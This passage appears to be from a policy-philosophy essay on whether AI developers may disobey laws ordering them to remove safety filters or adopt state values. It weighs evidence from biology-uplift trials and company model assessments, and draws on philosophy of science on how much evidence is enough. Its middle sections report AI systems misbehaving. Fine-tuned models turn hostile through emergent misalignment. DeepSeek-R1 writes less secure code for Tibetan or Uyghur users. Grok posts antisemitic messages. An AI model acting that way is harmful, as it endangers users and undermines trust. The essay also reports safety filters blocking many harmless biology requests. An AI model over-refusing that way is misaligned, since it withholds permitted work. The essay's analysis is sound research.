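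If ten developers all reason that refusing is pointless, all ten will comply and the 20 expected deaths will follow. But it is less clear how much this should matter to a company deciding whether to break the law alone. Barry himself leaves open whether harm that makes the victim worse off is morally equivalent to harm that would have happened anyway. A company whose refusal saves almost nobody is mostly avoiding taking part in the harm, which brings its case close to an appeal to integrity. It would do better to persuade its rivals to refuse with it, or the legislature to repeal the law.

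Even preventing 20 expected deaths a year may not justify disobedience. Few people think road workers may refuse to put up signs for a higher speed limit that would cause 20 more deaths a year. The pathogen law differs because a single attack could overwhelm hospitals and many of the victims would be foreigners. Officials can also count road deaths and lower the limit again, but they would learn much less from the pathogen law. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one attack would be about 1.5% with the law and 0.5% without it. There would most likely be no attack either way, so nobody would find out whether the developer had been right.

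These differences are reasons to give the risk more weight than the number 20 alone would justify. They don't provide an exact figure, and a developer that claimed to have one would be overstating what it knows.

### Very small chances of very large disasters

Expected deaths can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose somebody claims that a law has a one in ten million chance of killing a billion people. Multiplying gives 100 expected deaths, five times as many as for the pathogen law, even though nobody has given any reason to believe the claim.

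Anyone can make up a story in which almost any law leads to catastrophe. The company that objects to the state's position on abortion could say that the mandate might divide the country and start a war that kills a billion people. The legislature could reply that letting companies ignore laws might leave the country unable to control a future epidemic, and claim that this is twice as likely. Whoever named the bigger number would win, and anyone with a value-based objection could refuse a law on safety grounds.

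The multiplication is correct, but nobody can tell whether the probability is one in ten million or one in ten billion. The expected deaths are 100 at the first probability and 0.1 at the second. Suppose instead that evidence from tests and past attacks showed that the pathogen law raised the yearly chance of an attack by between 1 and 4 in 10,000. The law would then cause between 10 and 40 expected deaths a year, a wide range but still an informative one.

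A developer therefore needs to meet a standard of evidence before it uses expected deaths to justify breaking a law. It should be able to explain how the model's answer could lead to an attack. It should also have evidence that would have looked different if there were no danger, such as a test in which people with the model get further than people without it. Finally, its case for refusing should hold at the low end of its own estimates. If the law saves 15 lives a year, the range of 10 to 40 deaths fails this last requirement, because at the low end the law saves more people than it kills. That developer has good reason to ask the legislature to reconsider, but a weak case for open disobedience. Its case would be much stronger if better tests narrowed the range to between 18 and 25.

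The threshold concerns the quality of the evidence, so it doesn't exclude every small probability. For example, the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is very small, but astronomers can estimate it from craters and counts of asteroids, so a government can sensibly spend money on guarding against it.

A serious objection is that new technologies have no record of disasters, so the evidence may come too late. That is a good reason for a developer to pay for tests, warn officials or ask a court to suspend the law while the developer gathers evidence. These steps do little harm if the fear turns out to be baseless. The threshold for open disobedience can be higher, because a company that breaks the law on a false alarm harms the people the law would have helped and gives everyone less reason to trust the next alarm.

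According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, people should do as little as possible, because anything they do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. Charlotte Franziska Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the action raises someone's risk of harm as judged beforehand. A developer should likewise have to show that obeying a law would raise the risk of harm on present evidence, since both obeying and refusing could possibly end in disaster.

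### When a democracy chooses the risk

The main objection is that democracies are entitled to run risks. Voters in some countries have accepted nuclear power although an accident could spread radiation across a border, and some governments have funded research that makes viruses more dangerous to learn how to stop them. Foreigners had no vote on these decisions, and nobody could fully undo a bad accident. If a legislature may accept such risks for cheaper electricity, it seems it may also accept a risk from AI models for faster medical research.

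Danger alone doesn't cancel a law's authority, as the objection says, but a democracy's right to run a risk doesn't obviously include a right to make any particular company run it. Governments normally license reactors for companies that want to build them. They seldom order an unwilling company to build one, and ordering the company to remove the containment building would be stranger still. The pathogen law similarly orders a company to remove a safeguard, and also to supply the help itself.

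Governments sometimes compel people to take part in dangerous policies, as with military conscription. But a developer can usually avoid taking part by withdrawing its model from the country, much as an unwilling company can decline to build a reactor. Withdrawing fulfils its duty not to contribute without breaking the law. To justify openly disobeying the law instead, a developer needs a further reason, such as that the law forbids withdrawal or that hospitals would lose a service they need, and the profit from staying is not enough.

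The precautions also matter. Reactors have inspectors and emergency plans, and international treaties provide some compensation for accidents that cross borders. A mandate that gave only vetted laboratories supervised access to the pathogen answers would be much more like a nuclear licence than one that gave access to every user. A developer would have a much weaker case for refusing the restricted mandate.

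A developer may also be able to appeal to the state's own standards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the government closes any reactor with more than a one in a million yearly chance of killing 100,000 people. The pathogen law adds a risk of 2 in 10,000, which is 200 times the limit. The developer can then object without relying on its own view of how much risk is acceptable. Legislators might reply that they had compared the numbers and valued medical research more than electricity. If so, the developer's case would be weaker, because its remaining disagreement would be partly about values. But that reply would address only the risk to their own voters, because foreigners never agreed to the exchange and may get none of the benefit.

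## What tests show about the harm each kind of mandate can do

The pathogen law and the odds of an attack that went with it are invented, but a developer that refused a real removal mandate on safety grounds would need real evidence of danger. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which people try biological work with and without AI.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people near Boston, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading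 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

The tasks imitated reverse genetics, a method of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapy. Participants received goals without instructions and had to pick materials from a stock list that also included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

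| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the core sequence, but only nine people in the trial completed it, so a gap of one person isn't meaningful. AI seems to have helped people grow cells. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance among everyone who enrolled (P = 0.059) but met it among regular attenders (P = 0.025). People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner.

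Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success and with AI more than doubling it. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped.

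Lawmakers couldn't use this trial to show that the pathogen law was safe. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The biologists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%, overestimating both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. A developer's forecast could be wrong in the same way.

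The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that a removal mandate would probably abolish, so the trial is closer to the pathogen law than it might appear. But the comparison group had no AI at all, whereas someone planning an attack today could already ask a model with its filters on, which would presumably explain ordinary techniques such as keeping cells alive. For those techniques, at least, removing the filters should make less difference than giving people AI in the first place.

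The trial may understate the danger, because a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and might be a better biologist than the participants. But the attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, none of which the trial tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, particularly as models improve.

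### Advice and laboratory skill

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, the feel for a technique that people get from practice. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone perform a technique helped more than reading instructions. If tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, better chatbots wouldn't change much.

But the models also gave bad advice. In the DNA task they frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed the participants' transcripts for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026. They conclude that incorrect advice was frequent enough to be a barrier of its own, and that models from 2026 advise more accurately. The trial is therefore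 less reassuring, because the barrier created by the models' errors has been shrinking. Only another trial could show whether more novices would now succeed at the bench.

Computer-based studies show a similar improvement. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which plans made with and without a language model were about equally viable. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, a team from Scale AI, the University of Oxford, UC Berkeley and SecureBio ran a newer study covering eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. In that study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

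The figures 4.16 and 1.4 are only roughly comparable, since the first measures right answers and the second measures finished laboratory tasks. Still, a developer that quoted only the larger figure to a legislature would mislead it about what an attacker gains. The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. If so, a trial of novices misses some of the people a developer should worry about most.

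### What developers report about their newest models

AI companies test their own models before release, and their 2026 assessments are more worrying than the trial's results. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

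In its *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The CB-1 classification is also partly a precaution, because Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes.

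Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and one of its officers makes the final determination. Outside contributors included Deloitte, which supplied specialists in biological defence to probe the model for dangerous help, and Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company that provided two design tasks with unpublished data.

Anthropic counted one exercise as its strongest single piece of evidence of CB-2 ability. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than every pair that had one. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

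The result is some evidence that Mythos 5 had closed the gap between specialists and non-specialists, though not strong evidence, because there were only six pairs. The non-specialists would have taken both top places about one time in five if specialist knowledge had made no difference, and less often if the specialists had kept some advantage. Every pair also had the model, so the exercise can't show how well the same biologists would have done without it, apart from the graders' guesses about time.

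The exercises on attacks were also small. Anthropic asked five teams of three to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. The teams said it gave them moderate to high help with most steps, but outside testing found critical gaps in every plan. A trial on chemical agents compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic also listed weaknesses that kept Mythos 5 below CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and it sometimes carried out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. The company had not validated the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

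On 1 September, Anthropic reached the same two verdicts on Claude Mythos 5.1, the second "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's outside review objected that most of the CB-2 finding depended on human evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the chemical risk. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again gave a yes on CB-1 and a no on CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in these tests and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design, which had helped to run the crop exercise, and METR, which evaluates AI models, among the outsiders who tested it before release.

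These assessments are better evidence than the trial of what current models can do, but weaker evidence of what people can do with them. A company's judgement of its own product also needs an independent check before a legislature relies on it or the company uses it to justify breaking a law.

### What a removal mandate would take away

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with extra filters for biology and hacking, and gives Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners without the relevant filters. A law ordering Anthropic to drop those filters would in effect give everyone Mythos 5, so the company's statement about well-resourced threat actors is close to a forecast of what such a law would do.

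Anthropic also reported how the filters affect hacking performance. Mythos 5 scored far above an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, on tests such as writing code that exploits a security flaw. When Fable 5's filters detect such a request, they pass it to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 overall. The filters thus removed most of the newer model's advantage. The main biology exercises don't allow this comparison because participants used a version without safeguards, and no matching group used one with safeguards.

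If an order covered only filters, the refusals trained into the weights would remain, but they may offer little protection alone. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer) without the extra safeguards that customers' versions have. It refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. It also helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate, presumably by design, since the filters were there to catch the malicious requests it didn't refuse. A removal mandate is more dangerous when a developer relies on filters in this way.

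Filters also block a lot of harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests. Anthropic still barred virology, toxicology and other work that could be used for good or harm. If a legislature had ordered the same cut in June, Anthropic could have objected on safety grounds and then made it voluntarily two months later. To refuse a law on safety grounds, a company needs evidence about the specific answers the law requires, and "biology" is far too broad a category.

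There is less evidence on who would misuse the answers. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This suggests that the worry about trained users is not purely theoretical. But this is the company's own account, and work that could support a weapon could also be ordinary research. The account doesn't show how many such people there are or whether any intended harm.

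Some attackers might also get the help elsewhere. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered model, for instance by stealing its weights. Attackers with enough skill might instead use specialised tools that a chatbot's filters don't cover. Hindustan Times describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which models trained on genetic data helped design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that kill bacteria.

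The effect of a removal mandate is therefore rather uncertain. States and expert teams would probably gain the most from an unfiltered model, but they are also the most likely to have other ways of getting similar help. Novices have fewer alternatives, but they gained little in the only large laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues. The filters may matter most for people between these extremes, such as a small group with some biological training and no state support, but the trial didn't test them.

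### Narrow training with broad effects

Some value mandates, such as the law on herbal tonics and insulin, are dangerous because users may believe what the model says. A law about abortion or national values is less obviously dangerous, but training a model to comply with it might change how the model behaves on other subjects.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known effect of this sort, emergent misalignment, in which a model's bad conduct goes beyond what its training examples contain. They fine-tuned language models on code examples with security flaws that the answers didn't disclose. The models then gave hostile or dangerous replies to some questions unrelated to code. This wider effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security class, so what the models learned seems to have depended on the code's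 apparent purpose as well as the code itself.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why some test questions bring out the effect more than others. They varied the learning schedule, which sets how quickly the weights change during training, to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but found no strong example. They could, however, partly predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be from its internal activity on those questions before the narrow training.

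The first result suggests that a company facing a value mandate might not be able to remove side effects just by training more carefully, although adjusting the training schedule is only one of many things it could try. The second suggests that the company might get some warning of where side effects will appear.

No law required the training in these experiments, and Betley's training examples were plainly harmful. A legislature that wanted models to present its position on abortion as correct would instead supply examples written by people who believed it. A model trained on those examples might learn only the position, or it might also learn to play down inconvenient facts, which could do harm in a medical conversation. The experiments make the second outcome plausible but don't show that it happens. A developer might also comply through a system prompt or a store of approved documents,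 and the results of fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily carry over to those methods.

### DeepSeek and politically sensitive words

A possible real-world case is DeepSeek-R1, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, tested whether irrelevant political words affected the security of the code the model wrote. CrowdStrike's researchers ran the open weights directly, without the filters that might surround DeepSeek's own app.

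The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system based in Tibet. They sent each combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the code for security flaws. On a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

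CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of cases when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt contained no such description. That is a relative increase of 43%. The model also wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked it for a web application for Uyghurs, and the program left its administration page open to anyone. A website for football fans had milder flaws.

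The figure for Tibet probably overstates the effect a little. CrowdStrike had only about 250 answers for each description, so a gap of 8 points is slightly more than two standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence in a single comparison, but with 121 descriptions, chance alone could produce one or two gaps of that size. The drop in security appeared with several topics the Chinese government considers sensitive, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

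The cause of the bad code is uncertain. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that DeepSeek may have added training to satisfy them. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone taught the model to write bad code for Tibetans. It favors the explanation that the model learned to associate certain names with something negative and that the association spread to its programming, which would be a case of emergent misalignment. But CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to know the cause, so the link to a legal mandate is so far only a reasonable suspicion.

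The model may instead have absorbed hostile associations from Chinese text on the internet before anyone fine-tuned it, although censorship shapes that text as well. DeepSeek's refusals are easier to connect with political control. The model declined to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan, while Western models almost always complied. Even so, the company could have acted from caution or its own convictions, without any order from the state.

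China isn't a democracy, so the case is evidence about what value mandates do, not about whether companies are obliged to obey them. If an elected legislature's mandate had the same effect, it would harm people who never asked the model about politics. For example, a hospital serving Uyghur patients could end up with an insecure database because of a law about what chatbots may say.

### Grok and the company's own instructions

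*DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025), a newsletter, reported CrowdStrike's finding. Pairing DeepSeek with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is useful here because no law told xAI what views Grok should express.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the code around the model, which had added instructions that included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. xAI said the change was live for about 16 hours.

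The incident partly supports the warning about government interference with chatbots' values that people sometimes draw from it. It suggests that a few lines about tone and politics can have unintended consequences. A legislature that ordered similar lines could get similar results, and a company would be right to say so. But xAI made this mistake without any legal pressure, so the incident gives no reason to think that companies choose values more safely than lawmakers do. xAI also reversed it quickly, which weakens any claim that this kind of harm justifies breaking a law instead of complying, measuring the effects and reporting them.

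### What a developer could prove today

A developer that refused the pathogen law could show that current models without safeguards give skilled people substantial help on paper, that experts rated this help highly, and that filters can withhold much of what a new model adds, at least for hacking. It couldn't show that the help would lead to more successful attacks, or how many more. The laboratory trial's range for a typical task begins at 0.74, where AI makes success less likely, so a case for open disobedience based on that trial would fail if the true effect were at the low end of that range. To estimate expected deaths, the developer would need to know how many more attacks would succeed, and at present it would have to guess.

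These results are enough to justify asking for a delay or for restricted access, but on their own they seem too weak to justify open disobedience. A developer would have a stronger case than the published studies provide if it could describe a specific, dangerous answer its own model gives and let government specialists confirm it.

A better trial would compare a 2026 model with its filters on against the same model with them off, using people who have some training in biology. If 5% of the people with the filtered model completed the sequence, the trial would need roughly 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10% with the unfiltered model. Fewer people would be needed if the task were easier or the participants more skilled, since more of them would succeed.

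A developer that refused the abortion law could prove less today, but it could gather evidence more easily. It can't test whether the legislature is wrong about abortion, but it could test whether obeying damages the model in other ways. It could train one version that complies and one that doesn't, then compare them on medical questions, code and other tasks customers rely on. The developer already has the weights, and the test doesn't require anyone to learn virology. If the versions behaved alike on everything except abortion, the developer could object only to the law's values. If the compliant version gave worse medical advice or wrote less secure code for some customers, the developer would have a safety objection as well. It would then have to show that it couldn't repair the damage with further training or comply by a gentler method, such as a system prompt.

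## Who judges the danger

Tests can show what a model does, but someone still has to decide whether the results show enough danger to refuse a law. Danger is partly a matter of fact, which a company can get right or wrong whatever its politics, so safety-based refusals tend to get more respect than value-based ones. But deciding how much evidence is enough takes a value judgement, and the company making it has a business to protect.

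### What outsiders can check

Government scientists can check the pathogen developer's claim by testing its model, but no test could settle the dispute over abortion. If the model's instructions don't work, the developer was wrong and should comply.

Outsiders sometimes check companies' safety claims and find little behind them. Massachusetts voters approved a law on access to car data in November 2020 by 75% to 25%, according to CollisionWeek's *Federal Judge Dismisses Vehicle Manufacturer Lawsuit* (2025). The law required new cars with wireless data systems to have an open platform that let owners and independent repair shops read mechanical data, the law firm Seyfarth explains. It was much like a removal mandate because it ordered companies to lift a restriction. The carmakers' association sued. After a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2025, the association said the decision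 would "introduce potential security risks to our customers and their vehicles", according to the Boston radio station WBUR (2025). Carmakers also had a commercial reason to object, because customers who can't use an independent shop may have to go to a dealer.

The dismissal didn't settle whether the security risk was real. In a 2021 report to Congress on many kinds of repair restrictions, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, found "scant evidence to support manufacturers' justifications". The FTC relied mainly on public comments and submitted research, and its general finding doesn't rule out a flaw in this platform. A security engineer could look for one regardless of their opinion of the law.

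A forecast about rare attacks is harder to check, since decades could pass without one whether or not the developer was right. Outsiders can check only the earlier steps, such as whether the model gives instructions for an attack and whether trained people get further with them than without them.

### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that ethics enters even the parts of science that look purely factual. His argument runs as follows:

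1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compares two factory checks. People would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but they would want much less assurance that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

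The same goes for the laboratory trial with novices, where the result for growing cells narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance among all who enrolled. Scientists who use that threshold accept that they will wrongly report an effect about one time in twenty when a treatment does nothing. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. Whether the result is good enough to act on depends on what someone plans to do with it, and a legislature and a developer may have different plans.

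One objection is that scientists needn't accept a hypothesis, because they can report how probable it is and leave the decision to others. Rudner replies that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the probability, so the same question arises again. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, says critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise governments.

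But the objection helps a scientist more than it helps a developer. A developer that gives legislators its estimate and then does what they decide is acting as an adviser, but one that refuses to comply has already decided that the estimate is high enough to act on, which is the kind of judgement Rudner describes.

### Choices inside the evidence

The philosopher Heather Douglas takes the argument further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas argues that scientists run this risk well before they reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify unclear data and interpret the results.

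Her main example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In one study, researchers gave groups of 50 female rats different doses, and the rats on the lowest dose didn't get significantly more cancer than rats given none. Some scientists inferred that there is a safe dose. Others pointed out that 50 rats are too few to reveal an increase of one percentage point, which would matter a great deal across millions of people. Both readings were plausible, and countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

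The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought that the people who apply scientific results should weigh the consequences of error. Douglas replies that they often can't, because they never see the choices that shaped those results. AI developers make many such choices when they test a model, such as whether a plan for an attack counts as dangerous if it has a critical gap, and whether a tester who got lucky counts as a success. A legislature that receives only the verdict "significant uplift" can't tell how the verdict would change if the company had chosen differently.

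Values play different roles in refusals over safety and refusals over the law on abortion, though a company that objects to that law could argue that the two are alike because both rest on values. Douglas distinguishes these roles. When scientists refuse to experiment on people without consent, a value is their direct reason. With inductive risk, values only help to decide how sure scientists need to be, and a scientist who reasons from wanting something to be true to its being true still reasons badly. The pathogen developer's values work in this indirect way. If good tests showed that its model's instructions never worked, its fear of an epidemic would give it no reason to refuse. Better evidence wouldn't remove the other company's objection, because its values are its direct reason for refusing.

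The two refusals therefore differ less than people assume when they treat danger as a plain fact. The pathogen developer has to defend both its evidence and its choice of how much evidence to require. The public may reasonably want to make that choice itself.

### Who should set the standard

Douglas (2005), in *Inserting the Public into Science*, asks whose values should guide these judgements when the science will shape public policy. She argues that experts who make the judgements privately impose their values on everyone else, which no theory of democracy allows a small elite to do. She says experts should at least disclose the judgements. She also wants citizens to help decide, during the analysis, which errors matter most.

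*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates two objections to leaving AI's values to experts. One is that experts may produce worse results, for instance by deepening inequality. The other is that they would dominate everyone else even if the results were good. A developer with an excellent forecasting record could answer the first objection but not the second, which is close to the argument that private judgement denies other citizens an equal say.

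However, the public can't vote on every judgement in every experiment. Cairns, in *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*, suggests dividing the work roughly as legislatures and courts do. The public would decide what a category such as "pandemic" means, and experts would decide whether a particular outbreak fits.

Cairns illustrates this with the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) had described a flu pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". In May it dropped that phrase, and in June it declared a pandemic, which prompted governments to start their emergency plans. Swine flu turned out to be mild overall. Cairns accepts the view that the WHO changed the definition, probably because officials wanted those plans to start while they were still unsure how severe the disease was. A handful of officials made the change with no public input. They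 may have had good reasons for caution, but changing the definition was also a political decision.

AI companies are in a similar position, because they write and revise the thresholds they test their own models against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one developer 0% for how it decided what risk to tolerate. The graders found no sign that it had asked the public or regulators what level was acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that methods for judging a model's overall risk are still underdeveloped, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

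*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, would have somebody other than the developer set the acceptable failure rate before testing begins, because testing cannot reveal what rate society ought to accept. That seems right, but a rate may be hard to name for pathogens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to find common numerical limits for the dangers that AI companies describe and concludes that the evidence on biology is too limited to support one. A legislature could still set a standard in words, such as whether a system would seriously help someone with a science degree make a known weapon, and name a body to apply it.

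If the legislature had set a standard, and the body had found that the pathogen law breached it, the developer could base its refusal on that standard. Without one, the developer has to supply its own.

### An expert with something to gain

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, because they have the training records, the weights and the results of internal tests, including unpublished ones. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended his company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He said in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*, "I think we are a good judge of what our models can do reliably."

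Amodei said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough to choose targets without a human, which is a fair claim about reliability and supports one of the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things the law never anticipated, but knowing how a model works doesn't tell anyone how much surveillance a free country should allow. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also told CBS that crossing either limit would be contrary to American values. A company can sincerely object on grounds of both reliability and values, but its expertise counts only towards its claims about what the model does.

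A company can also profit from refusing. An order to let outsiders inspect a model might expose trade secrets, and an order to retain one costs money. A company that calls either order dangerous may be right, but it would have a reason to say so even if it were wrong. Financial interest can also lead a company to understate the danger of its own products. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of replacing established safety methods with vague ones of their own, which they say speeds military use and lowers safety standards.

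The other worry is that a company may present a moral objection as a safety one, because people take safety more seriously. Suppose the company that dislikes the abortion law commissions a small study, which finds that some users feel distressed when the model states the official position. The company then announces that the law threatens users' mental health. The distress may be real, but the company probably wouldn't have looked for it if the law had required the opposite position. Users on the other side of the issue may also be just as distressed by what the model says now.

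Outsiders can test for relabelling by comparing the standard of proof a company applies to the law with the one it applies to itself. If the company has kept features because they were popular, despite better evidence that they distressed more users, then distress isn't its real objection to the law. The same test applies to the pathogen developer. If it launched a model after estimating that the model added 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, it can't easily call a law intolerable for adding 1 in 10,000. It could say that it accepted the first risk because the benefits were large, but then it has to consider the law's benefits too.

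### How often a careful company would be wrong

Even an honest developer will sometimes refuse a harmless legal mandate. Suppose that 5 of every 100 mandates a developer receives are dangerous and 95 are harmless. The developer tests each one and refuses any that its tests flag. Under a looser standard of evidence, the tests flag 80% of the dangerous mandates and 10% of the harmless ones. Under a stricter standard, they flag 60% of the dangerous mandates and 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the percentages are averages over many sets of 100 mandates.

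| | Looser standard | Stricter standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous mandates refused | 4 | 3 |
| Dangerous mandates obeyed | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless mandates refused | 9.5 | 0.95 |
| Share of refusals that are right | 30% | 76% |

Under the looser standard, the company's tests catch four in five dangerous mandates, but about 70% of its refusals are wrong. Harmless mandates are so much more common that wrongly flagging even 10% of them produces more false alarms than there are dangerous mandates. If only one mandate in 100 were dangerous, the company would be right in only about 38% of its refusals, even under the stricter standard.

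A legislature that heard these figures would probably prefer the stricter standard, which produces 8.55 fewer wrongful refusals but lets through one more dangerous mandate. The looser standard is better if one missed danger does more harm than 8.55 wrongful refusals, which is quite possible for a law that might start an epidemic.

Suppose the developer thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and the legislature thinks it is 5 times as bad. They can agree on every figure in the table and still choose different standards. The developer's looser standard would produce some refusals that the legislature's would not. Those refusals are partly value-based, even though each concerns an epidemic, because they depend on how the developer weighs the two errors.

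The harm from a miss also depends on what other companies do. If rivals obey and still supply 90% of the help, a miss that would otherwise be 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal is perhaps only twice as bad, and the stricter standard is clearly better. This assumes that a wrongful refusal does as much damage as before.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to err on the side of safety when data are limited. This is sensible for decisions about what to build and release, where the company bears much of the burden of its own caution. It is less suited to decisions about disobeying a law, because disobeying over a false alarm hurts the people the law would have helped.

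Douglas points out that changing the standard only trades one kind of error for the other, and that reducing both takes a better test. One such test is to have the developer refuse a mandate only if an outside evaluator, with the error rates of the looser standard, also flags it. If their mistakes are independent, the evaluator will flag 80% of the 4 dangerous mandates the developer caught (3.2) and 10% of the 9.5 harmless ones the developer wrongly flagged (0.95). About 77% of the refusals are then right, and the pair catches slightly more dangerous mandates than the stricter standard does. But if the evaluator reuses the developer's tests and data, it will tend to repeat the same mistakes, and its agreement will add little.

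### The chief executive and the missing institutions

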